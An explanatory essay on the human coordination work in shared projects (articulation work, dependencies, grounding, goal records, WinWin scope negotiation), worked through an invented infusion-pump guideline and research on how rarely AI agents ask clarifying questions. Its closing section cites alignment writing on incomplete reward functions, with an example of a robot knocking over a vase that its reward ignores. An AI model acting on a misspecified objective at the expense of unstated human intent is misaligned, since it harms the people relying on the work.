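# The human work of coordinating shared projects, and how much of it AI agents can do

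## What coordination work is

Coordination work is everything people do to make their separate contributions to a shared project fit together, as opposed to producing them. Agreeing on a deadline is coordination work, and so is finding out why a colleague missed it. Sociologists described this work in hospitals and research laboratories in the 1980s, and computer scientists took up the subject because they wanted to build software for groups. It is newly relevant in practice because of AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions, such as editing files or sending messages, toward a goal. An agent can produce a long draft quickly, but that doesn't show whether it can get four organisations to accept the draft.

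### A guideline in ten weeks

Take an invented project. A health charity wants a 40-page guideline on the safe use of infusion pumps, the machines that deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. Four people have ten weeks to produce it: a sponsor from the charity, a clinical lead from a teaching hospital, a lawyer from an outside firm and an editor from a medical publisher. An AI agent writes the drafts. Each of the four is a party, meaning a person or organisation with a stake in the work and its own view of what the work is for. Before the guideline can come out, somebody has to do the following, roughly in this order:

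1. Agree what the guideline is for. The sponsor wants fewer accidents, while the lawyer wants a text that exposes nobody to a lawsuit.
2. Settle the scope, which is what the guideline will and will not include. Pumps that patients use at home are an obvious doubtful case. The answers go into a specification, a written statement of goals, scope and constraints.
3. Decide between conflicting instructions, as when the clinical lead asks for a firm dose limit and the lawyer asks for softer wording.
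4. Divide the work so that the chapters fit together.
5. Schedule the work, chase late contributions and manage each handoff, the passing of unfinished work from one person or agent to another.
6. Write in one shared document without undoing each other's changes.
7. Keep the text accurate and catch drift, the gradual parting of a document from what the group now intends.
8. Approve the final version and accept accountability for it: the duty to explain the result and bear the consequences if it is wrong.

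The tasks don't follow a strict order. An objection from the lawyer in week eight can reopen the scope, and then several of the later tasks start again.

### Articulation work

Much of the work of coordinating a project is joining its pieces and rejoining them when something goes wrong. In *The Articulation of Project Work*, Strauss (1988) used the term "articulation work" for the specifics of putting together tasks and sequences of tasks, and of aligning larger units such as subprojects, so that the work keeps flowing. "Articulation" is meant in the anatomical sense, in which bones articulate at a joint.

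One of Strauss's examples is a patient recovering from routine surgery. To prevent a chest infection, the patient has to breathe deeply and cough up phlegm at intervals, which hurts. The nurse therefore has to time the exercises around the pain medication, so that the pain is not at its peak. The nurse also has to explain the exercises before the operation, because afterwards the patient is often too heavily medicated to understand. If the nurse forgets, or the surgery was an emergency, the patient may later refuse to cough. A respiratory therapist may then have to bring a machine, and the visit may not coincide with the pain relief because the nurse was busy with someone else. Hospital staff consider none of these steps especially complicated. The problems arise in timing the steps and passing information between them.

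Strauss also listed how people bring about such arrangements: they negotiate, persuade, teach, manipulate and sometimes coerce. Strauss thought the division of labour and the flow of money and staff would not last long without these dealings. This matters for automation because software can easily compute a schedule in which the clinical lead reviews two chapters in week four, but getting the hospital to release the clinical lead that week takes negotiation.

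In 1992 Kjeld Schmidt and Liam Bannon brought the idea of articulation work into computer-supported cooperative work, the study of how people use computers to work together. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) describes articulation work as people selectively bringing up and negotiating parts of a joint effort so that everyone has the context for their own part. A newsletter commentary on the 1992 paper, *taking cscw seriously*, tells designers that software can support articulation work but never replace it. The commentary was aimed at project-management software, which mostly stores plans and leaves the talking to people. An AI agent can write to a lawyer, read the reply and move a deadline, so that conclusion needs to be tested again for each task.

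### Dependencies

Strauss's account is good on upsets and persuasion but less useful for predicting where a project will need coordinating. The standard tool for that comes from *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, a 1994 survey by Malone and Crowston that defined coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". A dependency is a relation in which one task needs, constrains or competes with another. The survey sorted the common dependencies into kinds and matched each kind with methods that people, firms and computer systems use to handle it. The table applies these kinds to the guideline.

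| Dependency | In the guideline project | Common ways to manage it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | Three chapters need the clinical lead, who has four hours a week | First come, first served; priority order; a budget of hours; a manager's decision |
| Task assignment (a special case of shared resource) | Somebody qualified has to check the dose tables | The same methods, or bidding for the task |
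| Prerequisite | The lawyer cannot review the chapter on alarms until the clinical lead has settled its advice | Notification, sequencing, tracking |
| Transfer | The settled chapter has to reach the lawyer | Delivery just in time, or a stock of finished chapters |
| Usability | The lawyer has to be able to tell recommendations from background | A standard format; asking the lawyer; letting the lawyer help design the format |
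| Simultaneity | All four must attend one meeting; two people must not rewrite the same paragraph at once | Scheduling, synchronisation |
| Task and subtask | The chapters together have to achieve the guideline's purpose | Choosing the goal, then breaking it down |

Prerequisite, transfer and usability dependencies all arise when one activity produces something that another uses. Usability is the easiest to overlook, since a chapter can arrive on time but in a form the lawyer cannot use.

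The list was not meant to be complete. Malone and Crowston also mention two divisions of a company that share a reputation because they deal with the same customer. Four organisations with their names on one cover share a reputation too. A later account, P2P Foundation's *Coordination Theory*, adds "fit", as when one engineer designs a car's engine and another its body, and the two parts have to go into the same car. Chapters of a guideline depend on each other in this way. If chapter two defines a "high-risk drug" by one list and chapter five by another, the guideline may be dangerous even if each chapter is sound by itself.

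Malone and Crowston treated dependencies as links between tasks, while several earlier writers had treated them as links between people or departments. Crowston, Rubleske and Howison (2005), in *Coordination Theory*, point out that this lets an analyst move a task to a different actor and see what follows. In their restaurant example, cooking and eating depend on each other, and waiting staff manage that dependency by taking the order, so that the food suits the customer, and by carrying the plate to the table. If customers have a terminal that sends orders straight to the kitchen, nobody has to take the order. They also describe an internet café where customers ordered coffee and cakes through a website and staff still carried them to the table. The dependency remained, but the website had replaced the waiter's order-taking.

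Managing one dependency can create another. When waiting staff carry food from the kitchen to customers, somebody has to tell them when it is ready. Similarly, an agent that drafts the guideline saves the parties much of the writing, but somebody has to tell it what the clinical lead and the lawyer agreed by phone.

Crowston and colleagues concede that coordination theory offers concepts for describing a process but no laws yet for predicting one, and that their analyses tend to set aside how groups decide and communicate. That omission matters a great deal for the guideline, because the table can show where the lawyer must wait for the clinical lead but not how the two of them could resolve a disagreement.

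### Why so little of it is on record

Malone and Crowston call good coordination "nearly invisible" and observe that people notice it most when it is missing, for instance when they sit on a runway because the airline cannot find a gate. Strauss made the same observation about hip replacements. If all goes to plan, the staff may feel that the coordination is automatic, though it depends on years of earlier negotiation over equipment and procedures.

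Coordination work is also hard to see when it is done skillfully. Schmidt (1998) argued that competent colleagues tell each other only what they need to know, so as not to complicate each other's work, and compared them to acrobats who make an act look effortless. An editor who settles a clash between two chapters with one call, without involving the lawyer, has done the job well and left no visible sign of the work.

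People tend to get credit for work that others can see. Star and Strauss (1999) argue in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* that no work is visible or invisible by nature, and that people see work through indicators such as straining muscles or finished artifacts. For the guideline, the indicator is 40 printed pages. The clinical lead can point to chapters in it, but whoever coordinated the project has nothing in particular to point to. For some people, coordination is at least an official duty. Strauss contrasted them with the secretaries of research projects, "usually unsung" coordinators who did much of the fitting together without being assigned to it.

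The gap in the record matters more once an agent joins, because an agent has only the record to work from. Lindley and colleagues studied seven members of a machine-learning research team and found that the team's slide decks preserved its decisions, while the trade-offs and rejected alternatives mostly stayed in the memories of those who had attended the meeting. This is one team, and the paper offers its cases as illustrations, but the finding is what we would expect from the older sociology. Recording everything doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers' own shared workspace held 186 meeting transcripts, and the volume made it hard to work out the common ground, meaning what collaborators know and know that the others know too.

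### One principal or several

A principal is a party whose instructions an agent is meant to follow and whose interests it is meant to serve. Most people know AI as a system with one principal, the person typing. The guideline project has four possible principals, and it is not obvious which of them count. The charity pays for the agent, the editor gives it most of its instructions, and the hospital has the most to lose from a wrong number.

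Even a single person's request can be ambiguous. Larsen-Ledet (2026), in *Generative AI at Work*, imagines a quality inspector who also chairs the staff welfare committee and asks an AI system to draft an email summarising complaints about test equipment. The right email depends on which role the inspector is writing in and who will read it. But the system can ask the inspector, whose answer resolves the ambiguity.

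When a project has several principals, asking them what they want may settle nothing. An instruction to shorten the chapter on alarms probably means fewer words if it comes from the editor, but it may mean fewer promises if it comes from the lawyer. Intent is what a party wants from the work, including what it has not said and may not yet have decided. It differs from one party to the next, and none of them can speak for the rest without authority. Lindley and colleagues saw a mild form of this in a small scientific team whose agent put structured questions to the group, where three members gave three different answers to one question. Parties from separate organisations also have things to keep from each other, such as the lawyer's private view of the charity's legal risk, so an agent that serves all of them cannot pool everything it learns.

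Current tools fit this situation badly. The ones the scientific team used were designed for "a single driver". One person tended to type while the others commented aloud, and some of the disagreements and side decisions never reached the agent.

People often answer such worries by promising a human in the loop, meaning that a person must supply, check or approve something before the automated work continues. Lindley and colleagues list four forms of oversight from research on software development: control set in advance, joint planning, real-time monitoring and review afterwards. Under the strict definition, a person who watches the agent draft, or reads the chapter a day later, is in the loop only if the work stops until that person responds. With four principals, the phrase also leaves unclear which person must respond, and the editor's approval of a dose limit is worth very little.

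### Mundane and productive articulation

Telling an agent what it needs to know is a kind of articulation work, and also articulation in the everyday sense of putting things into words. Larsen-Ledet divides it into two kinds. Mundane articulation only makes the output suit the person and the situation, as when an academic asks for help with the structure of an article and has to explain yet again that this means a scholarly article, not a news story. Productive articulation also advances the person's own understanding of the task. A familiar example is a worker who starts explaining a problem to a colleague and sees the solution before the colleague has spoken.

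In the guideline project, reminding the agent that "pump" means an infusion pump is mundane. Deciding whether the readers are ward nurses or the managers who buy the pumps is productive, because the parties may not realize they had different readers in mind until they try to answer. Better access to files and past conversations could make the reminder about pumps unnecessary, but it could not supply a decision about readers that nobody has made. An agent that made a plausible guess about the readers would save an hour but give the parties a text whose purpose they had never discussed.

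The boundary is less clear than these examples suggest. Saying how much one already knows about a subject can be a chore, but it can also reveal a hidden assumption. Larsen-Ledet proposes the distinction without testing it on users, and leaves open whether the two are separate categories or ends of a spectrum. The boundary is even less clear in groups. When the clinical lead explains to the agent that nurses often silence pump alarms, the clinical lead learns nothing, but a lawyer who reads the exchange may be learning this for the first time and may want a chapter changed. If the agent had already known about the alarms, the clinical lead would not have had to explain, and the lawyer might not have found out.

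### The question to ask of each task

For each of the eight tasks there are three possibilities: an agent can do it, a person must do it, or it would disappear if fewer people were involved.

A person may have to do a task for either of two reasons. The agent may lack the skill or knowledge, in which case a better system or a better record may allow it to do the task. Or the task may consist of a party's own choice or promise, as when the hospital accepts responsibility for the dose limits. An agent can prepare the papers, but greater skill does not give it the hospital's authority to accept that responsibility.

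On whether coordination work could disappear, Malone and Crowston note that there is nothing to coordinate where there is no interdependence. If the clinical lead wrote the whole guideline alone with an agent, nobody would have to find a meeting time for four people. Lindley and colleagues are more cautious. They argue that agents may change who coordinates, but that the people and agents involved still need compatible understandings of the work. That is plausible for teams like the ones they studied, which kept working as teams, but it leaves open how much coordination remains when an agent replaces some of the members.

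Most tasks will mix coordination with other work. When the lawyer's comments on chapter three are overdue, for example, an agent can notice, send the reminder and rearrange the schedule around the delay. The legal opinion has to come from the lawyer if the charity wants a professional to take responsibility for it. If the clinical lead were also a qualified lawyer, nobody would have to chase the comments, but somebody would still have to check the chapter against the law.

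## Agreeing what the work is for

The first of the eight tasks is to agree on the purpose of the guideline. At the opening meeting, the sponsor proposes a sentence, the other three nod, and the editor writes it down. This looks like the easiest task and can take ten minutes, but it fails if the four people understand the sentence differently.

### How people reach an understanding

The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe how people in conversation try to establish that they have understood each other's words, and so make those words part of their common ground. They call this process grounding. In one conversation they analyse, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. On their account, the man succeeded in asking his question only once she had shown that she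 understood it, not when he finished his sentence.

A contribution to a conversation has two phases. One person says something, and the other accepts it by giving evidence that they understood. The listener may not notice that anyone spoke, may notice but not catch the words, or may catch the words and miss what the speaker meant. A listener who notices the problem asks a question, and the two clear up the misunderstanding before going on.

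The absence of complaints is weak evidence of understanding, so people look for positive evidence. Continued attention helps, as does a nod or an "uh huh". A fitting reply is usually better evidence, since someone who answers a question sensibly has probably understood it. When the exact words matter, people repeat them back. Callers to British directory enquiries did this more than 70% of the time when an operator gave them a telephone number.

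Understanding is never perfect, and people stop checking it when they believe it is "sufficient for current purposes", as Clark and Brennan put it. Two people in the same conversation can disagree about what is sufficient. A father teaching a five-year-old to work a machine may keep checking that the child understands long after the child is satisfied. In the guideline meeting, the sponsor wants to get the project started, and a vague sentence is good enough for that. The lawyer will need far more precision, but may not realise it until there is a draft to review.

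Email makes some of this easier and some of it harder. The sender can revise a message before sending it and the recipient can reread it, but the sender cannot see the recipient nod or frown at each sentence. Sending a message also takes more effort than speaking, so people put more into each one. If the sponsor emails two pages on the aims of the guideline and the lawyer replies "Fine", the lawyer has accepted a dozen statements at once without showing an understanding of any of them.

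### One sentence, two meanings

Suppose the editor wrote down "The guideline will set out safe practice for infusion pumps." The clinical lead takes "safe practice" to mean what the best wards do, a target most hospitals have yet to reach. The lawyer takes it to mean the minimum a hospital must do to avoid being negligent. Both say they are happy with the sentence. They then discuss whether the guideline should cover dose checks, and they agree again, because dose checks would be included under either meaning.

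In week five, the agent uses the clinical lead's notes to draft a recommendation that a second nurse check every dose before the pump starts. The clinical lead sees this as a good aim, but the lawyer thinks it puts at fault every ward that has only one nurse on at night.

Neither of them was careless in week one. Each had the evidence people normally rely on, an acknowledgement followed by a sensible next remark, but that evidence fitted both readings equally well. To find the difference, somebody would have had to ask a question whose answer depended on the reading, such as whether a ward with one nurse at night would fail the guideline.

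The lawyer may also have understood the clinical lead perfectly and disliked the idea. Li, Zhu and Narechania point out in *Alignment-Process-Outcome* (2026) that "I'm okay with that" can express support or reluctant compliance, depending on the situation. They also argue that a team that agrees at once may settle early on a mediocre solution. The paper is conceptual and offers no data, but its argument fits the guideline well. If the clash had come out in week one, the parties might have decided to label each recommendation as a minimum or a target, which would probably serve readers better than treating them all as one or the other.

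The parties do not have to agree about everything. Team researchers use the term "shared mental model" for the compatible understandings that let team members work together. Lindley and colleagues trace the idea to a 1993 synthesis by Cannon-Bowers and colleagues, which covered both the task (goals, procedures, equipment, constraints) and the team (roles, norms, expertise). The overlap can be partial. The lawyer does not need to know how to program a pump, but does need to know that the clinical lead knows, and which recommendations rest on that knowledge. Lindley and colleagues treat a difference as harmful when it gives people incompatible expectations about actions that depend on each other. The difference between a minimum and a target is harmful in this sense, because the clinical lead and the lawyer must both approve the same recommendation.

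### Three groups at work

Lindley and colleagues watched the same difficulty arise in three groups that used AI agents in 2026. One was the scientific team in which three members answered one question differently. The team was spread over several places and analysed large biological datasets. The researchers followed four of its members from March to June through group and individual interviews, five observed working sessions and selected chat transcripts. The team had adopted a practice it called question loops, in which the agent asked structured questions one at a time and the members settled their intentions before the analysis went ahead. The members often gathered around a single session to argue out the answers.

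The loops exposed the disagreement, which the three members had not known about. Members said they left such sessions with a common language and a clearer idea of which questions mattered. Clark and Brennan describe a similar technique in ordinary talk, where a speaker breaks difficult information into instalments and checks each before going on. The agent supplied the questions, but the members reached agreement by arguing about the answers. If only one member had answered, the agent would have received one clear answer and missed the other two.

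The second group was the machine-learning research team whose slide decks left out the reasons for its decisions. Lindley and colleagues ran a workshop with the members, interviewed each one and later sent a survey to check the findings. The team set written objectives every quarter, worked in two-week cycles and met weekly in smaller groups, but members still described times when everyone believed they were pursuing the same objective but had slightly different ideas of the priorities or of what would count as success. Since nobody openly disagreed, nothing prompted a correction until the next meeting. Agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one member could follow, and the team had no way to check that output against a shared account of what it wanted. In the guideline project, an agent could draft three chapters between meetings, all based on the clinical lead's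 reading of "safe practice".

The third case is the authors' own shared workspace, which they used from March to October 2026. They wrote their goals into files that agents read first. The team's thinking often changed in meetings and drafts while the written goals stayed the same. The workspace held transcripts of those meetings but not the team's conversations with agents. An agent that began with the goal files could therefore start from a goal the team had already abandoned.

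All three groups were small, AI systems helped analyse the interviews, the third case is a self-study, and nobody compared a team that used question loops with a similar team that did not. The cases show that capable people with written goals can disagree for weeks without noticing, but we cannot infer from them how common this is or how much of it question loops prevent.

### How often models ask

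The scientific team had to design its question loops deliberately, because language models tend to proceed on a guess by default. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) reported the first careful measurements of this tendency. The researchers took 100 real conversations from each of three settings (emotional support, language teaching and persuasion) and had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, write the expert's next turn. The model's turns were on average 77.5% less likely than the human turns to contain an acknowledgement, a follow-up question or a request for clarification. In the emotional-support conversations, human helpers gave acknowledgements in about 13% of their turns and the model in about 1%. The humans asked for clarification in 3% of turns and the model never did.

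A prompt meant to correct this raised the share of turns with follow-up questions from 11% to 42%, compared with 28% for the human helpers. It produced few clarifying questions, and those came at different points from the humans'. The paper also reports that training a model on people's preferences between answers eroded its grounding. A plausible reason is that people comparing single replies see a question as a poor answer.

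Chat logs from ordinary users show a similar pattern. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) reports that users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns when the assistant was a model and in 3% when it was a person. Models and human assistants both asked for clarification in 2% of their turns. These comparisons are rough because the tasks differed. Misunderstandings also tended to recur. In one of the logs, 12% of conversations showed signs of a misunderstanding at the first opportunity, but the rate rose to 30% straight after an earlier one. This is a reason to settle the purpose of a project before an agent has written much.

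Newer models ask questions more often, though they differ widely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models incompletely described workplace tasks and a tool for asking the user questions, with 100 sessions per model. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, their first question came on average 43% to 50% of the way through the work.

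The most detailed recent measurement is *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that work with files and software tools. It uses several versions of 48 practical tasks, including one complete version, one with an ambiguous goal and one with no stated goal. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with four harnesses, which are the software that assembles a model's context and manages its use of tools. With complete instructions, the agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. When the goal was missing, they asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs and succeeded in 12.5%. When the goal was ambiguous, they asked in 13.2% and succeeded in 25.0%.

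The agents asked about ambiguous goals less than half as often as they asked about missing ones. The clinical lead and the lawyer had the same trouble with ambiguity. An ambiguous goal is harder to notice than a missing one because everyone can carry on working from their own reading of it.

The test did not answer the agents' questions, which lowered their success rates. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers would have raised success to 36.6% for missing goals and 31.6% for ambiguous ones. Both figures are still far below 76.5%, mainly because agents asked no question in most runs. How often they asked depended partly on the harness, the software around the model. With one of the four harnesses, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, and with the other three they asked in roughly 9% to 11%. A team that wants more questions can therefore probably get them by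 changing the harness rather than waiting for a better model.

An agent that asks more questions does not necessarily do better work. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to prefer questions that bear on the task and that the user can answer. On incompletely described programming tasks, it did as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. This result suggests that developers can train models to judge whether a question is worth interrupting the user.

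We can learn only a limited amount about the guideline from such tests. *AM-Bench* specifies the intended task beforehand, and an agent succeeds by recovering it. The four parties have no such answer for an agent to find. An agent that asks only the editor what "safe practice" means will get a usable reply and could do well on such a benchmark, while the clinical lead and the lawyer still disagree as much as before.

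### Who repairs the misunderstandings

When a model does not request clarification, a person usually has to find and fix the resulting mistake. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 designers, developers and AI practitioners at large technology companies. It describes a common pattern in which a user refines a prompt several times and the exchange looks like teamwork, but the user does most of the repair by working out what the model got wrong, supplying the missing assumption and steering the work back. The interviewees mainly dealt with this by narrowing the task, having the system restate its assumptions, and providing explicit ways to revise or undo its work. The study did not measure how well these remedies work.

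*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows in more detail how repair fails. In its experiment, 40 people each worked with GPT-4.1 on a series of puzzles. One partner could see a target pattern of four pieces and described it by text message, and the other had to choose the right pieces from a set of 24, many of them alike. In half of the pairs, the partner giving instructions could also see the other's progress on the puzzle.

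When two people do such a task and one of them cannot see the work, they normally compensate by checking more. The pairs of person and model instead asked for fewer clarifications, made fewer repairs and solved fewer puzzles than when they shared a view. One participant, unsure of a move, asked the model "is that right?" The model answered that it could not see the participant's progress and went straight on to the next instruction. Another participant told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. People also adapted to the model's language, for example by adopting its identification numbers for the pieces.

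Poelitz and colleagues caution that these results come from one model, GPT-4.1, which was already old when the paper appeared. The value of a shared view seems likely to last, since it helped the pairs even though the model was poor at asking questions. In the guideline project, a short sample chapter in the first week would provide that shared view. The lawyer would see the recommendation about the second nurse while it was still a single sentence.

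People seem to take more trouble when more is at stake. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 249,834 conversations, found that users engaged more actively with the output as the stakes rose, and that conversations about high-stakes tasks were nearly twice as long as those about throwaway ones. Clark and Brennan's account would predict this, since a more serious purpose calls for better evidence of understanding. But serious tasks may also be harder or need more correction, and we can't tell from a conversation's length which explanation is right.

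When a project involves several parties, the person who corrects the agent's misunderstandings may miss the ones that concern someone else. The editor does most of the typing and would quickly spot a misunderstanding of the house style, but has no particular reason to notice if the agent misreads what the hospital means by "safe".

### Storing goals where agents can read them

One proposed remedy is to keep a lasting record of the work's purpose that agents can consult. In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI system typically receives a request without the reason for it. The right summary of a report, for example, depends on whether the user is preparing for a meeting or drafting a proposal. They propose storing goals as structured entries, each linked to the relevant people, decisions and documents.

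The design follows from three features of human goals. People leave many of their goals unspoken, so the system has to make them explicit. Goals change, so the entries need continual updating. Goals also form hierarchies in which a small task serves a broader aim, sometimes while hindering another, so the system has to record those relations. The proposal illustrates the design with a diagram that separates the goals people have endorsed from those a system has inferred.

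The entries would come partly from people's own statements and partly from inference, both of which have weaknesses. In a 2008 study by Bond and colleagues, cited by Molinaro and colleagues, people left out objectives that they later recognised as important. Inference misses priorities that have left no trace in anyone's files. The proposal therefore has AI systems suggest goals and people revise and endorse them. Some evidence suggests that endorsement matters. In an experiment by Chi and colleagues (2026), which Molinaro and colleagues also cite, people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on AI-generated ones, even when those were equally relevant and better written.

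A goal store would help with part of the guideline project. An agent that knew the broader aim was fewer accidents might, for instance, put the most dangerous errors first without being told to. But a goal store would do little by itself about the sentence on safe practice, because everyone, including the agent, could read the entry and it would still have two meanings. Lindley and colleagues note that representing a goal does not ensure that people interpret it compatibly, or that it stays current. In their cases, the machine-learning team had written objectives and still diverged, and the researchers' own goal files fell behind their thinking.

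They also cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues, which found that giving coding agents files of background context raised the cost of running them and did not generally improve their success. Such files typically hold instructions about a codebase, so the finding counts only partly against storing goals. The proposal is a position paper and reports no trial of a working goal store. The question therefore remains open, though a store that holds only the agreed wording seems unlikely to solve the problem.

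A more promising version would record each goal's status along with its text. Lindley and colleagues suggest tracking whether a goal is current or superseded, and how far the participants accept or oppose it. They stress that this status can differ between participants. The entry for the guideline might then show that the clinical lead accepts "safe practice" as a target, that the lawyer opposes that reading, and that the sponsor has not considered the matter. An agent that read this would have grounds to stop before drafting the recommendation about the second nurse. However, somebody would have to keep the entry up to date, and the lawyer would have to be willing to record an objection where the other organisations can see it.

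An agent could do much of the work of filling in such an entry. It could ask each party separately whether a ward with one nurse at night would fail the guideline, so that nobody just agreed with the first person to speak, and then set the four answers side by side. The parties would still have to choose between a minimum and a target, because that depends on what each organisation is prepared to support. If the clinical lead were writing the guideline alone, there would be no misunderstanding with the lawyer to resolve, but the clinical lead would still face the same choice. They might make it without noticing, because nobody else would be there to read the sentence differently.

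## Settling what is in and out of scope

Parties who agree on a purpose can still disagree about what to include. Suppose the four have agreed to label each recommendation as a minimum or a target. They still have to decide whether the guideline covers pumps that patients use at home. The sponsor wants to include them because worried families phone the charity about them. The clinical lead has never worked with one, the lawyer dislikes giving advice to readers without training, and the editor has only 40 pages.

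In most groups, somebody collects the requests and asks why each person wants theirs. The sponsor, for example, mainly wants families to have something reliable to read, and a two-page leaflet would do. The sponsor can then drop the chapter in exchange for the clinical lead checking the leaflet. Other requests are refused, such as the clinical lead's wish to compare brands of pump, which the lawyer will not accept. (In a software company, the person who refuses is often a product manager, who also answers for the choice.) The group writes its decisions, including the refusals, into the specification. Otherwise somebody will notice in week six that home pumps are missing and assume that everyone forgot them.

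Later changes to the scope go through change control. Whoever wants a change puts it in writing, somebody estimates how it would affect the deadline and the other chapters, and the people with authority accept or reject it. The scope can still be reopened, but doing so takes some effort.

### Requirements in large projects

Software engineers have studied this procedure closely, and they call the agreed requests "requirements". Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe (1988) interviewed staff from 17 large projects for *A field study of the software design process for large systems* and examined three problems that affected productivity and quality: requirements fluctuated and conflicted, too few people knew the field the software was meant for, and communication broke down.

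Each of the three problems makes the others worse. In *Field Study Of The Software Design Process For Large Systems*, a commentary posted on a programmers' wiki, Johnson quotes the study's observation that designers needed scenarios of how people would use a system, but that customers too seldom passed them on. Another contributor to the page, Martine Devos, adds that users may not know the scenarios or may not want to share them, for instance when they have informal workarounds to the official procedures. Nurses who routinely silence pump alarms might not tell a charity that they do, and a scope based on the official procedure would then leave out one of the main dangers.

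Most of these projects were military and employed hundreds of people for years, so we should not expect four people with ten weeks to have as much trouble. But even two parties can disagree about scope, and the better argument does not always win. A field study co-authored by Gloria Mark found that organisations building large systems decided on their requirements through a mixture of authority, negotiation and working out what the problem was. The charity is paying for the guideline, so the sponsor's view of home pumps will probably count for more than the editor's.

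### The WinWin method

Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the University of Southern California, turned the procedure into an explicit method called WinWin. *WinWin Extensions for the Evolutionary Design of Complex Systems* (Boehm, 2000) traces the supporting software to a frustrating experience with a $100 million programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. Each monthly meeting ended in an agreement that seemed to make progress, but by the next meeting the participants had separately "reinterpreted" it, undoing much of that progress. They needed six months to reach a shared vision.

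In WinWin, each party states its "win conditions", the things it needs from the project. If nobody objects to a condition, it becomes an agreement. If somebody does, they record the objection as an issue, and the parties propose options until they find one that everyone accepts. The negotiation ends when agreements cover every win condition and no issue remains open. Nobody is likely to get everything they asked for. Boehm argues that the process is worth the trouble because a deal at one party's expense usually ends up hurting the others. A quick and sloppy product suits the developer and the customer at first, but the users suffer, the developer's reputation is damaged, and the customer pays again to have the work redone.

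A later version, EasyWinWin, includes a way to find the interests behind requests. Participants type ideas anonymously for 30 to 60 minutes, typically producing 100 to 300, and a moderator helps them condense these into about a third as many win conditions. Everyone then scores each condition for importance and ease. Where scores differ widely, the moderator asks why someone might give a high or low score, without asking how anyone voted. The lawyer could then explain what is wrong with a chapter on home pumps without presenting the objection as their own.

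An agent could take over much of this work. It could condense the 300 ideas, find duplicates and track which option answers which issue. *Requirements Negotiation Using Multi-Criteria Preference* explains that earlier attempts at automation were laborious because people had to represent each party's viewpoint and the subject matter in a formal language before software could detect conflicts. Language models read ordinary prose, which should remove much of that labour. An agent could not take over the trades so easily. Boehm says that the hard issues still require "horse-trading, persuasion, lobbying", and an agent cannot give up the sponsor's chapter without the sponsor's authorisation.

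### What the trials found

In 1996, 15 student teams used WinWin to negotiate with university librarians over 12 multimedia archives, such as a collection of scanned medieval manuscripts. Every team delivered its first package of plans on time, although four failed the first review. Then the librarians saw prototypes and wanted to redo the negotiations. Boehm calls this the "I'll know it when I see it" syndrome, and the following year's teams built prototypes while they negotiated. By the third year, only one team in 20 failed the first review, and the clients' average rating had risen from 4.46 to 4.74 out of 5. These gains can't all be attributed to WinWin, because the instructors were improving the whole course at the same time and no comparison group used another method.

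Only one of the first year's archives went into use, because only one client had the money, staff and facilities to keep one running. All the parties had agreed on the scope of the other archives, but nobody had provided for their upkeep. The parties to the guideline could easily make the same mistake by agreeing on 40 pages without asking who will revise them when a new pump comes out.

Boehm and Egyed (1998) report in *Software requirements negotiation* that most win conditions were uncontroversial. If that holds elsewhere, an agent could process most requests and leave people a fairly short list of real disputes. But in *Comparing software system requirements negotiation patterns*, Egyed and Boehm compared 23 teams negotiating over an imaginary library system with 14 teams negotiating over real systems, and found that repeatable results were harder to achieve in the real projects. Tests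 of AI agents nearly always use invented clients, so they may make negotiation look more predictable than it is.

The WinWin software supported over 100 negotiations at two universities, but the companies and agencies that tried it did not keep using it, partly because its rules were so strict. To correct a typing error in an item that was locked for a vote, users had to deactivate all the locked items and copy them into new ones. A later version ran on a wiki, but according to *Process Implications of Social Networking-Based Requirements Negotiation Tools*, each team ended up with 30 to 50 pages, and the work of maintaining them outweighed the benefits. Agents do this kind of clerical work well, so a method that was too tedious for people in 2000 may be practical now.

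### Why no written scope is complete

A specification will have gaps however carefully the parties negotiate it. Economists and lawyers have long studied the same problem in contracts. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every possible situation, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people almost never write one. Its simplest example is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties surely don't intend the buyer to pay for rotten peas, or the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, but this seemingly complete agreement includes neither exception.

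Some gaps are oversights. Others remain because drafting a clause for a remote possibility is more work than it is worth. The parties may leave out a term, such as a promise that the chapters will be "clear", because no outsider could verify it in a dispute. They may also postpone a question. If the regulator is due to publish new rules on home pumps in week four, it makes sense to wait and renegotiate then. Finally, a party may keep quiet for strategic reasons. The hospital might not suggest a chapter on pump maintenance if doing so would reveal that its own maintenance is behind schedule.

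Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that instructions to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. They were writing about systems that learn from a reward function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour. They call errors in such formulas "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In an example they borrow, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. One day there is a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't account for vases.

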